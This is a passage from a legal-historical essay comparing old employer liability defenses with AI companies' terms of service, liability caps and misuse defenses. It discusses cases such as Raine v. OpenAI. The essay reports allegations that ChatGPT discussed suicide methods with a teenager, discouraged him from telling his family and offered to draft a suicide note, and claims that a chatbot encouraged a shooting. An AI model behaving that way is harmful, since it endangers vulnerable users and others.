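Other families could not sue because Pennsylvania's courts had ruled that relatives living abroad had no claim over a death, even if the employer had been careless. Of the 526 dead men, 149 had left dependents in Europe.

Workers could also sign their claims away. A claim agent might arrive within days of an accident with cash and a release form. A worker who later wanted to cancel the release needed "clear, indubitable and convincing" proof of fraud or misunderstanding. Some railroads built releases into their relief funds, to which workers paid monthly dues. A member who accepted the fund's benefits after an injury gave up the right to sue. Pennsylvania courts would not enforce an agreement to give up negligence claims in advance, but they upheld this arrangement because the worker made the choice after he was hurt. Eastman objected that the worker had already paid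 for the insurance, so the railroad was making him give up one of two things he was entitled to. Several states banned the practice by statute.

The three defenses affected settlements by changing what each side expected from a trial. Suppose a widow could win $3,000, her lawyer would keep a third, and the defenses leave her one chance in five of winning. Her claim is worth $400 to her on average, perhaps three years from now, so an offer of $200 today is hard to refuse. If removing the defenses raised her chances to three in five, the claim would be worth $1,200, and the company would probably have to offer more.

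The evidence for this effect is mixed. In Minnesota, James Croyle found that employers paid families $1,104 more when investigators blamed the employer for a death, which was well over a year's average earnings. But payments were only $56 lower when the death came from a normal hazard of the job, where assumption of risk should have applied, and that difference could easily have been chance. At the Stonega mines, the company paid all 52 injured workers whose claims its lawyers thought might succeed, but it also paid dozens of the 80 whose claims the lawyers thought would fail. In Michigan, workers who missed five days or less received wage payments almost as often as those who missed months, although nobody would have sued over so little. Fishback and Kantor think some employers paid to keep good workers.

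The defenses were only part of the reason payments were so low. Many workers would have struggled to prove negligence even without these defenses, and the cost of going to court discouraged people with good claims too.

### Would stricter application of the law have helped?

A system that paid only when the employer was at fault might have left more families with nothing. Fishback and Kantor collected studies of accident causes, which attributed between 0.2 and 47.8 percent of accidents to employer fault. On those figures, such a system would have rejected at least 52 percent of claims, compared with the 44.5 percent of families who actually received nothing.

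The highest of these estimates comes from Eastman's data and includes accidents that workers had also helped cause. She attributed 30 percent of 377 fatal accidents solely to employers or their managers and 28 percent solely to the dead man or his co-workers. She found that both sides had contributed to 16 percent and that nobody was to blame for the remaining 26 percent. Under the fellow-servant rule and contributory negligence, families had a clear claim only when the employer or its managers were solely at fault, and assumption of risk would have defeated some of those claims. Yet about three-quarters of the married men's families in the county received something.

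All these judgments of fault are unreliable. Pittsburgh managers routinely told Eastman that 95 percent of accidents were due to the injured man's carelessness, but she found some sign that the worker was at fault in only 32 percent of deaths. Even that figure may be too high, because her main source was testimony from the company's own employees, who could most safely blame the dead man. Some of the lower estimates of employer fault come from Germany and Washington State under workers' compensation, and Fishback and Kantor warn that guaranteed payments may have made workers there less careful.

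The argument's bigger weakness is that it counts families and ignores how much they received. Suppose Allegheny County's employers had paid full damages, at the low estimate of ten years' earnings, to the 30 percent of families with a clear claim. The average across all families would have been three years' earnings, but it was about half a year's. Applying the rules strictly would have saved employers money only if fewer than about one family in twenty had received damages. In practice, employers paid small settlements to many families, including some with no legal claim, and far too little to families with strong claims.

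### Did wages make up the difference?

Shaw had presumed that wages already covered the danger. Fishback and Kantor tested this in a 1992 paper, *Square Deal or Raw Deal?*, which they summarize in their later chapter. They asked how much wages rose as workers' expected losses from accidents increased. If accidents cost the average worker $10 a year more in one industry than in another, full compensation would mean $10 more in annual pay.

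In Kansas in the mid-1880s, men received about $6.30 of that $10. In Maine in 1890 they received $3.80, and in California $22. The researchers found no premium for women in Indianapolis or children in New Jersey, though the risks in those jobs may have been too small or too similar for one to appear.

Comparisons within an industry give Shaw's presumption more support. Underground coal miners earned about 14 percent more than men doing similarly skilled work on the surface. On the railroads between 1892 and 1909, pay rose with the risk of death by an amount that implied a value of life roughly equal to a worker's lifetime earnings. The presumption therefore holds up best for railroads, the industry Shaw was writing about, although this evidence comes from at least fifty years after *Farwell*.

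Employers clearly bore part of the cost of accidents through wages. But a range from 38 to 220 percent is too wide to support a general presumption that pay matched risk, and in two of the three states men were underpaid for the risk even on average.

Even where wages did include a premium for risk, few men in Pittsburgh could have bought enough insurance with it. Eastman knew the wages of 440 of the dead men, and 52 percent of them had earned less than $15 a week. A companion study of the Pittsburgh district estimated that a family of five needed a minimum of about $15 a week to stay healthy. Insurers charged more for dangerous occupations, so the men who most needed a policy faced the highest prices.

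Company relief associations offered cheaper insurance, but it did not cover much. About 23 percent of the dead and injured belonged to one. The Westinghouse Machine Company's association charged 50 cents a month and paid $150 for an accidental death. Of the 132 families that Eastman followed, only six had more than $3,000 from the man's insurance or savings, and those six men had all earned at least $20 a week. She estimated the average family's loss at $14,271. Among men who earned more than $15 a week, the share who left their families nothing fell quickly as income rose, which suggests that many men went without insurance because they could not afford it.

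## Do AI terms of service work like the old assumption of risk?

In *Farwell*, Shaw had to presume that an engineer had accepted the risk of a careless switchman, because the engineer's contract did not mention injuries. Before using a chatbot, a customer agrees in writing to bear the risk of errors and to limit what the AI company will pay, even if the company was careless. These terms probably defeat most users' claims for lost money. They are much weaker against claims for physical injury and do not bind strangers, but they can make both injury claims and strangers' claims harder to pursue.

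### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, ChatGPT and its other consumer services come "as is," meaning OpenAI does not promise they will work well, and people use the output at their "sole risk." Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain similar wording. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, and its terms of October 27 also disclaim responsibility for personal injury. Google (2026) makes no promise of accuracy in its US terms of July 30. Microsoft's (2025) Copilot terms, which took effect on October 24, 2025, described the chatbot as "for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft has since confirmed that this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*.

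Anthropic's terms date from October 8, 2025, and an archived copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic consumer terms* (2026) shows they were still in use on October 21, 2026.

Users also take on a duty to check the system's output. OpenAI requires them to evaluate it for accuracy before using or sharing it, and Anthropic tells them not to rely on it without independent confirmation. Google tells them not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. A company can use such a clause to argue that the user was at fault, much as OpenAI has cited breaches of its terms in *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's death.

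The terms differ more in how much the companies will pay and where a user can bring a claim. Some require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, and some forbid class actions, in which many people sue together. Some require the user to indemnify the company, which means covering its costs if someone else sues over what the user did. Microsoft's cap comes from a general agreement for its consumer services, in which Microsoft (2025) also tells users they bear the entire risk. Microsoft's (2026) summary of changes taking effect September 30 lists a new arbitration provider but no new cap.

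| Company | Most it will pay a consumer | Must a consumer indemnify it? | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No, only businesses | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; no class actions |
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Yes | San Francisco courts |
| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater; no limit for gross negligence | No, only businesses | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
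| Microsoft | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | Yes, for Copilot | Arbitration; no class actions |
| SpaceXSI | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater; no limit for gross negligence | Yes | Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback; no class actions |

If a subscriber has paid $20 a month for a year and loses $5,000 by following a chatbot's wrong tax advice, she could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, Google or SpaceXSI, $120 from Anthropic, or $20 from Microsoft. She might get nothing, because all five companies also exclude indirect losses, and Anthropic excludes direct ones too.

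A cap this low can make a worthwhile safeguard unprofitable. If 10 million people subscribe and one in 10,000 suffers such a loss each year, the losses come to $5 million. A safeguard that prevents them for $1 million is worth having. But with a cap of $240, the company owes at most $240,000, and if only one victim in twenty claims, it owes $12,000. The company might still pay for the safeguard to keep its customers, but not to avoid liability.

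The ban on class actions helps keep claims low in number, since few lawyers would take a case worth $240. OpenAI does allow users to go to small claims court. If the same lawyers file at least 25 similar arbitration claims within 90 days, OpenAI's terms combine them into batches of up to 50.

The companies apply the same approach to agents. Anthropic and Microsoft make users responsible for the actions their systems take on users' behalf. SpaceXSI disclaims all liability for such actions, including dealings with banks, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for supervising an agent and for what it does, including its purchases. A man whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship while he slept would struggle to recover the money under any of these terms, even though he had less chance to see the danger than the brakeman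 who saw the worn switches on his line and kept working there.

### What business customers get

Businesses receive one protection that consumers lack. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require Anthropic to defend a paying customer and pay any judgment if someone claims that the customer's authorized use of the system infringed their copyright or other intellectual property. The usual cap on Anthropic's liability does not apply. OpenAI makes a similar promise to business customers, but withdraws it if the customer ignored the safety features or should have known that the output was likely to infringe.

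These promises suggest that AI companies can pay for some harms when customers want protection badly enough, but the promises do not cover physical injuries. If the hospital had bought its diagnostic system on Anthropic's standard terms for $60,000 a year, and then paid $1 million to a patient whose tumor the system missed, the hospital could recover at most $60,000 from Anthropic. The patient did not agree to those terms and could still sue, but the hospital would bear most of the cost.

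The hospital would also have had to warn its staff to check the system's factual claims. OpenAI goes further with its healthcare version of ChatGPT, telling users to use their own judgment about patients and not to analyze medical images with it.

Business terms are better than consumer terms in some respects and worse in others. Anthropic sends business disputes to arbitration and bars class actions, while its consumers can go to court. In its older *Business Terms*, which it appears to have replaced, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation and did not cap its liability for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. Its consumer terms contain neither protection. Large customers can also negotiate changes, but individuals who click through a sign-up page cannot.

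### The miner who signed his claim away

AI terms of service are more like contracting out, in which a worker agreed before any injury to give up his right to compensation, because the original assumption of risk defense did not require a document.

Britain's Employers' Liability Act of 1880 removed part of the fellow-servant rule. It let workers sue their employers over defective equipment and over the negligence of supervisors and some railway workers, including those in charge of switches. A British worker in Farwell's position could have sued over the switchman's mistake, although the act limited damages to about three years' earnings.

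Employers soon used contracts to avoid liability under the Employers' Liability Act 1880. In *Griffiths v. Earl of Dudley* (1882), a coal miner had agreed to seek compensation for any injury only from a fund to which the earl contributed. After he died at work, his widow sued under the act. A county court judge thought the agreement was against public policy, but the Queen's Bench Division disagreed. Mr. Justice Field thought workmen could generally make sensible bargains for themselves, and doubted that public policy applied when the agreement affected only their own interests. Because the widow's right depended on her husband's, his agreement defeated her claim too.

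A bill to ban contracting out failed in 1894, when the House of Lords insisted on allowing the practice. Three years later, Britain's first workers' compensation law permitted it only if an official certified that the employer's scheme was at least as generous as the law. In 1948 Parliament abolished the fellow-servant rule and voided any term in an employment contract that would restore it.

American courts were generally more hostile to such agreements. Georgia's highest court enforced one in 1873, but Ohio's refused to in 1886, and courts in many other states agreed with Ohio's. The relief funds that Eastman described avoided this problem by getting the release after the accident. Iowa banned that arrangement in 1898, and the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad v. McGuire* (1911). Congress banned it for interstate railroads in 1908 but let a railroad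 subtract its contributions to a worker's benefits from any damages it owed.

The miner's family could turn to a fund. An AI user who gives up a claim gets the service itself, often free, and a possible payment unrelated to the size of the loss. Even the 1880 act's limit on compensation rose with a worker's wages. But a miner could lose his job for refusing the earl's terms, while most people lose little by refusing a chatbot's. Field's faith in free bargaining is therefore easier to defend for someone planning a vacation with ChatGPT than for the miner, provided the user knows what the terms contain.

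### When courts refuse to enforce the terms

Few users know what they are agreeing to. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked shoppers on software companies' websites and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the license agreement. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six AI services from the viewpoint of a consumer in the European Union, raised new concerns about responsibility and liability, and cited earlier research showing that people do not understand such terms well.

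Courts ask whether the company gave clear notice of its terms and whether the user did something that signaled agreement. They do not usually require proof that the user read the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the company's sign-up screens did not make it clear enough that continuing meant agreeing. A company can usually fix that problem by having users check a box to agree.

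Other limits depend on the content of the clause. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth and gave it to his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed, and the car hit a wall and injured her. Fine print on the order form limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts. New Jersey's highest court refused to let that clause block her injury claim, partly because nearly all American carmakers used the same warranty, so buyers could not find a better one elsewhere. The court also allowed Helen to sue although she had signed nothing. People comparing chatbots today have slightly more choice, but only between different caps on the company's liability.

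*Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) concerned a hospital that made patients sign a release before admission. Hugo Tunkl signed while in great pain and under sedation, and later sued over negligent treatment. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release. It listed several features that suggest a waiver of liability for negligence is against the public interest: the service is suitable for regulation, practically necessary and open to the public; the provider has much more bargaining power than the customer and doesn't let the customer pay extra for protection; and the customer is under the provider's control. A waiver can be invalid without having all of these features.

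An ordinary chatbot has some of these features. It is open to nearly everyone, the user cannot bargain, and none of the five companies' consumer terms lets users pay more for full liability. But a court may doubt that a chatbot is a practical necessity, and the company does not control its user the way a hospital controls a patient. California courts have often enforced waivers for gyms and sports on similar grounds. The case against a waiver would be much stronger if a clinic required patients to accept one before an AI system examined their scans.

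OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all choose California law in their consumer terms. A California statute bars companies from using contracts to escape liability for fraud or willful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the California Supreme Court held that contracts cannot cap damages for willful injury either. Most AI errors are not willful, so a victim who can prove only carelessness must usually rely on *Tunkl* or on unconscionability, a rule that lets courts refuse to enforce extremely unfair terms. California courts look for both an unfair way of obtaining agreement and an unfair result, and strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other.

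The law restricts liability waivers more for physical injury than for lost money. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most US states apply to sales of goods, courts presume that a limit on consequential damages is unconscionable for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial losses. Courts also generally refuse to let sellers of new products disclaim liability for injuries from defects. Both rules help an AI user only if the court treats the system as a good or a product. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury that its negligence causes, whether or not the system counts as a good or product. New EU product rules forbid contractual exclusions, and the proposed AI LEAD Act would restrict them in the United States.

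Minors can usually cancel their contracts. OpenAI and SpaceXSI accept users as young as 13 with a parent's permission, and SpaceXSI's terms also bind the parent. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), a California appeals court let a minor cancel his agreement with a video game maker, including the arbitration clause. Even a parent's signature might not give up the child's right to sue. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), New Jersey's highest court held that a mother could not waive her 12-year-old son's negligence claims in advance but could bind him to arbitration.

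### Why arbitration clauses are harder to avoid

As *Hojnowski* illustrates, American courts are much more willing to enforce an arbitration clause, which moves a claim to another forum, than a waiver, which ends it. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that California could not reject an arbitration clause simply because it barred consumer class actions.

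Once a case goes to arbitration, the arbitrator usually decides whether the liability cap is valid. OpenAI lets a court decide whether its arbitration agreement is enforceable but leaves most other issues to the arbitrator. Arbitration decisions do not bind later courts, so one victim's success against the cap may do little to help the next victim. SpaceXSI would also keep any arbitration confidential. A nineteenth-century worker who lost in court at least left a public record that reformers could use to argue for a new law.

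SpaceXSI's users also have only one year to bring federal claims and two years and a day to bring state claims. Texas law voids contractual deadlines shorter than two years.

In September 2025 a mother testified to a US Senate subcommittee as Jane Doe. She had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over harm to her son. She said the company had forced the family into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100, and had then failed to take part in the arbitration. A spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that Character.AI had never offered her $100 or asserted that its liability to her was limited to that amount. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits brought by several families, which left the validity of the cap undecided in those cases.

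A company could have benefited from the cap even without enforcing it. Suppose a family has a $300,000 injury claim with a 40 percent chance of success. After the lawyer takes a third, the claim is worth $80,000 to the family on average. A one in four chance that an arbitrator will uphold a $100 cap lowers that to about $60,000, before counting the cost of arguing about where to bring the case. The widows Eastman described faced a similar calculation when a claim agent offered them cash.

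A clause may deter people even when it is clearly void. Meirav Furth-Matzkin (2019), in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, asked tenants how they would respond to a dispute with a landlord. Those who had read an unenforceable lease clause were much more likely to bear costs that the law placed on the landlord. All five AI companies limit their clauses to what the law permits, but a user without a lawyer is unlikely to know what it permits.

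### People who never agreed

A contract normally binds only the parties who agreed to it. A pedestrian hit by an AI-controlled vehicle, or a person falsely accused by a chatbot, has not agreed to any terms of service.

But terms can indirectly affect a claim by someone who never agreed to them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters, who had not agreed to OpenAI's warnings about errors, sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because those warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The court also relied on the fact that the journalist had not believed the statement, and that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss. The decision would help OpenAI less in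 a case where readers believed a false statement and acted on it.

A person harmed by someone else's use of an AI product may also have an account of her own, and the company may then invoke its terms against her. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualized images of her that other people had made with Grok. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, alleging that its terms required her to bring any claim there. SpaceXSI's current terms expressly apply the Texas requirement to disputes over content that other users create. If courts enforce that requirement, a victim who once used the product could lose her choice of court even if her own use had nothing to do with her injury.

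Whether terms of service bind a user's family is a harder question. In *Griffiths*, the court held the widow to her husband's agreement. American courts disagree about whether arbitration agreements bind families in wrongful-death suits. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2009 that a dead worker's agreement did, while a Pennsylvania appeals court held in 2013 that a nursing home resident's did not. The parents of someone who died after using a chatbot could therefore have a right to a jury in one state and not in another.

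### Could users give real consent?

In *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Amy Stein (not the historian of *Priestley*) argues for rebuilding assumption of risk instead of discarding it. She observes that the defense requires a person to face a danger knowingly and voluntarily. Early users of AI often choose it eagerly, so they may appear to have accepted the risk, but they seldom understand what might go wrong. She proposes borrowing from informed consent, the medical rule that a doctor must explain a treatment's important risks before a patient can agree to it.

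This would address the main weakness of current terms. A user who reads that output "may not always be accurate" learns almost nothing about whether to trust a particular answer. A more useful warning would include how often the system fails at the user's task, how serious the failures are and whether the user could notice them. If companies had to give such warnings before using the defense, they would have more reason to measure their systems' errors.

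But medical consent works partly because a doctor talks to one patient about one procedure. A chatbot may answer questions about tax, medicine and car repair within an hour, and its developer may not know the error rate for any of them. If the company adds more warnings, users will probably ignore those too. Consent also means less when an employer requires its staff to use the chatbot, and it cannot protect someone who never used the chatbot.

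Informed consent is also narrower than the clauses AI companies use now. A patient who accepts a 2 percent risk of infection has not agreed that the surgeon may operate with dirty instruments. If courts followed the medical rule closely, a user could accept the risk of errors that remain after careful development, but not of those that result from a developer's failure to test. That would be a sensible limit on the defense, but it would not settle who should pay for the remaining errors, especially when the developer could reduce them more cheaply than users could avoid them.

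### Which claims do the terms stop?

The comparison with assumption of risk is strongest when a user loses money. Courts often enforce caps on liability for commercial losses, and a consumer who could defeat the cap may decide that a $5,000 claim is not worth pursuing. But negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses, so some of these claims would fail even without a contract. A business can also negotiate the terms or buy insurance, and the developer's promise to cover copyright claims moves one financial risk back to the developer.

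For personal injury, the terms less often defeat a claim. *Henningsen*, *Tunkl* and consumer laws give injured users several grounds for challenging a waiver, and minors have more. The terms matter mainly because they can move the case into arbitration, lower the settlement and discourage people who believe what they signed from suing. Injured AI users can argue that their acceptance of the risk was invalid, which workers facing the old defense usually could not, but they need the time and money to make that argument.

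When a system harms someone other than the user, the terms mostly shift the cost after the victim has won. If an agent published an attack on a volunteer and its operator had accepted Anthropic's or Microsoft's consumer terms, the company could ask the operator to cover its losses from the volunteer's suit. Courts read such clauses narrowly when a company uses them to recover losses from its own negligence. Texas requires the contract to state expressly that it covers the company's own negligence, and SpaceXSI's indemnity clause does not. Most individuals could not pay a large judgment, so the developer would still bear much of the cost. A business with assets or insurance is more likely to be able to pay, and OpenAI and Google require indemnities only from businesses and other organizations.

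## Does blaming the user work like the old contributory negligence?

AI companies blame their users for harm, as employers once blamed workers by pleading contributory negligence, but in most American states a victim's carelessness now reduces the award rather than eliminating it. Blaming the user can still cost victims a lot, especially when the user and the victim are different people. Many states make a company pay only for its own share of the fault, so the victim has to collect the rest from a user who may have no money.

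### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that its replies discussed methods of suicide, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and included an offer to draft a suicide note. They are suing OpenAI for negligence and strict product liability, and seek damages and court-ordered safeguards for minors.

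The parents blame OpenAI's design choices. By their account, OpenAI originally had ChatGPT refuse to answer questions about self-harm, but replaced that rule in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The new instructions were to give suicidal users space to feel heard and never quit the conversation, but also not to encourage self-harm. The parents allege that OpenAI then took self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025. They say Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

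In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that, if anything had, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" was at least part of the cause. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, reports that the company accused Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT while underage and pointed out that the terms forbid using it for suicide or self-harm.

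OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Adam had shown signs of risk for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to the insurance news site Carrier Management. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) countered that the family had quoted selectively from the chats, and said the company had given the court the transcripts.

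Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts bear mainly on causation, because they raise the question of whether he would have died anyway. The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that OpenAI had a safeguard that often worked. But if the system detected a crisis 100 times, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that Adam's use was unforeseeable.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that by August the court had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. In October the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, which it expected to join the coordinated cases. One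 concerns a 15-year-old who, the group says, had no history of mental health problems. If that is right, OpenAI could not use its argument that the user was already at risk in his case. The families were still pursuing their claims on December 1, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), and no jury had yet decided whether misuse was a valid defense.

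### When is misuse a defense?

Misuse usually protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager tried to scent a burning candle by pouring cologne on it, and the cologne caught fire and burned a friend standing nearby. Although this was a misuse of the cologne, Maryland's highest court upheld the jury's award to the friend because the company could have foreseen that its flammable cologne might come near a flame, even if it could not have predicted that someone would pour it on a candle.

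Other uses are too remote for the manufacturer to be liable. In *Venezia v. Miller Brewing* (1980), a boy threw an empty beer bottle at a telephone pole, and the glass injured his eye. A federal appeals court ruled that the brewer did not have to use bottles that could survive being thrown at a pole.

OpenAI will struggle to show that it could not foresee suicidal users, because its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. If the parents are right about the May 2024 instructions, OpenAI had also planned how the model should respond to such users. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that AI companies' public warnings give plaintiffs similar evidence, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candor. That would be bad for safety, since users and regulators learn about many risks from those warnings.

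But foreseeing misuse does not make a company liable for it. A knife maker knows some customers will stab people but cannot make a useful knife that prevents this. The Raines must still show that OpenAI's design or warnings were inadequate and that better ones would probably have saved their son.

A court decides whether a user was negligent by asking whether the user took reasonable care. It usually compares a minor like Adam with a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience. Violating a safety law can be negligence in itself because a legislature has decided what care people must take, but breaking terms of service is not, because they are only a contract that the company wrote. A broken rule can still be evidence of carelessness if it warned of the danger, but a clause requiring a parent's permission does not tell a teenager what might happen without it.

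North Carolina comes closer to treating a broken rule as fault. Its product liability statute bars a claim if the victim used a product against clear and adequate instructions that the victim knew or should have known about. To use this defense for a chatbot, a company would have to show that the chatbot was a product and that a clause in its terms of service was an adequate instruction.

Many nineteenth-century railroads forbade brakemen to step between moving cars to couple them, although brakemen who obeyed might not have kept the trains on schedule. Courts often ruled against brakemen who broke the rule and lost a hand. But they commonly disregarded the violation if the railroad knew its men regularly ignored the rule and had done nothing about it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline and never stopped it. If they can prove this, they can argue that OpenAI should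 not be allowed to rely on a ban it did not enforce.

Some courts go further and ignore the victim's carelessness when the defendant had a duty to protect against it. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a young worker put his hand under the ram of a punch press that had no guard. New Jersey's highest court would not let the manufacturer plead contributory negligence, because a guard exists to protect workers who make that mistake. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the same court applied similar reasoning to a hospital patient who jumped from a window, because her caregivers' duties included preventing her from harming herself.

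OpenAI can answer that a chatbot company does not take custody of its users as a hospital does, and that a California court does not have to follow New Jersey's decisions. Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California has also let juries reduce damages for a victim's fault in strict product liability cases. *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, lists comparative fault among OpenAI's defenses. If a jury found both OpenAI and Adam at fault, it could reduce his parents' damages by his share of the fault.

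### When a user attacks someone else

When a chatbot user attacks someone, the victim has not misused the chatbot. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

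Courts usually hold only the criminal responsible for a deliberate crime, unless another party was careless precisely because it failed to guard against that kind of crime. A hardware store has no reason to question a man buying a hammer unless he says he plans to attack someone with it. A chatbot company may receive such a statement in writing, but it also receives enormous numbers of messages from people writing crime novels or making jokes, and checking them all would intrude on their privacy.

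In *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, Rinkerman (2026) says one of the main unsettled questions is whether chatbot providers must look for likely misuse and for users with bad motives. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida found that the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide had alleged enough to sue Character.AI's makers for negligence. That ruling concerned harm to the user, and a duty to protect strangers would go considerably further.

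If the Florida State plaintiff can establish a duty, blaming the gunman may not reduce what OpenAI owes. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker shot a man in a Walmart parking lot. The Florida Supreme Court held that the store and the owner of the shopping center could not reduce their share of the damages by assigning fault to the attacker, whose crime they should have guarded against. Florida's legislature changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but an AI company would need another way to avoid it.

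A company sued over a user's crime therefore has a strong incentive to win on duty or foreseeability before trial. OpenAI also asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide because a similar case was pending in state court. The judge refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but the decision was about which court should hear the claims and did not address misuse.

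### From losing everything to losing a share

Georgia's early practice of reducing damages eventually became the American norm. Congress adopted comparative fault for interstate railroad workers in 1908, and Mississippi adopted it for injury cases generally in 1910. Most states waited until the late 1960s or later. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), a driver turned left across the path of a speeding taxi, and the trial court denied her any damages because she had been careless too. The California Supreme Court replaced contributory negligence with a rule that reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, however large.

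Most states have adopted a compromise that reduces the award for the victim's fault but eliminates it once that fault reaches a threshold, usually 50 or 51 percent. At the threshold, one more percentage point of fault can cost the victim about half the damages.

Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still apply the old bar to ordinary negligence claims, although the District exempts most pedestrians and cyclists hit by vehicles. In *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013), a volunteer coach in Maryland jumped up and hung from the crossbar of an unanchored soccer goal, which fell and crushed his face. The jury found that both he and the association had been careless, so he received nothing. Maryland's highest court kept the rule because the legislature had repeatedly considered changing it and had not. A dissenting judge criticized the rule as outdated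 and objected that it still defeated injured people's claims.

Where contributory negligence is still a complete defense, an AI user who fails to check an answer could recover nothing. In Maryland, the user might avoid this by bringing a strict liability claim for a defective product, which contributory negligence does not defeat. But North Carolina and Virginia do not recognize strict product liability in tort, so a user there would usually have to prove negligence or sue for breach of warranty.

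### One injury under five rules

When more than one defendant is at fault, a second rule determines how much each must pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the damages from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The victim collects the same total under either rule if every defendant can pay, but may collect less under several liability if one cannot.

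Suppose a restaurant cook asks a company's AI assistant whether a sauce is safe for people with nut allergies. The assistant wrongly replies that it is, and the cook serves the sauce without reading the label. A diner who forgot to mention her serious nut allergy when she ordered suffers $100,000 in damages, half for medical bills and lost wages and half for pain and suffering. A jury puts 20 percent of the fault on the diner, 30 percent on the company and 50 percent on the cook, who owns the restaurant and has no insurance.

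| Rule | Diner receives if the cook can pay | Diner receives if the cook has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault with several liability | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $80,000 | $55,000 |
| Comparative fault, with the cook's unpaid share divided among the others | $80,000 | $60,000 |

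California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but not for pain and suffering, so the company would owe $40,000 for the bills and wages, after the deduction for the diner's fault, plus 30 percent of the $50,000 for pain and suffering. The rule in the last row, from a model statute called the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, divides the cook's unpaid $50,000 between the diner and the company in proportion to their fault. The diner loses $20,000 of it, and the company pays the other $30,000. Some states, including Texas, impose joint liability only on a defendant with more than half the fault, so this company would pay only $30,000 there.

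Because the diner is only 20 percent at fault, the 50 and 51 percent thresholds do not affect her. If the jury had put half the fault on her, she would receive nothing in a state that bars victims at 50 percent, but could still claim $50,000 in a state that bars them at 51 percent.

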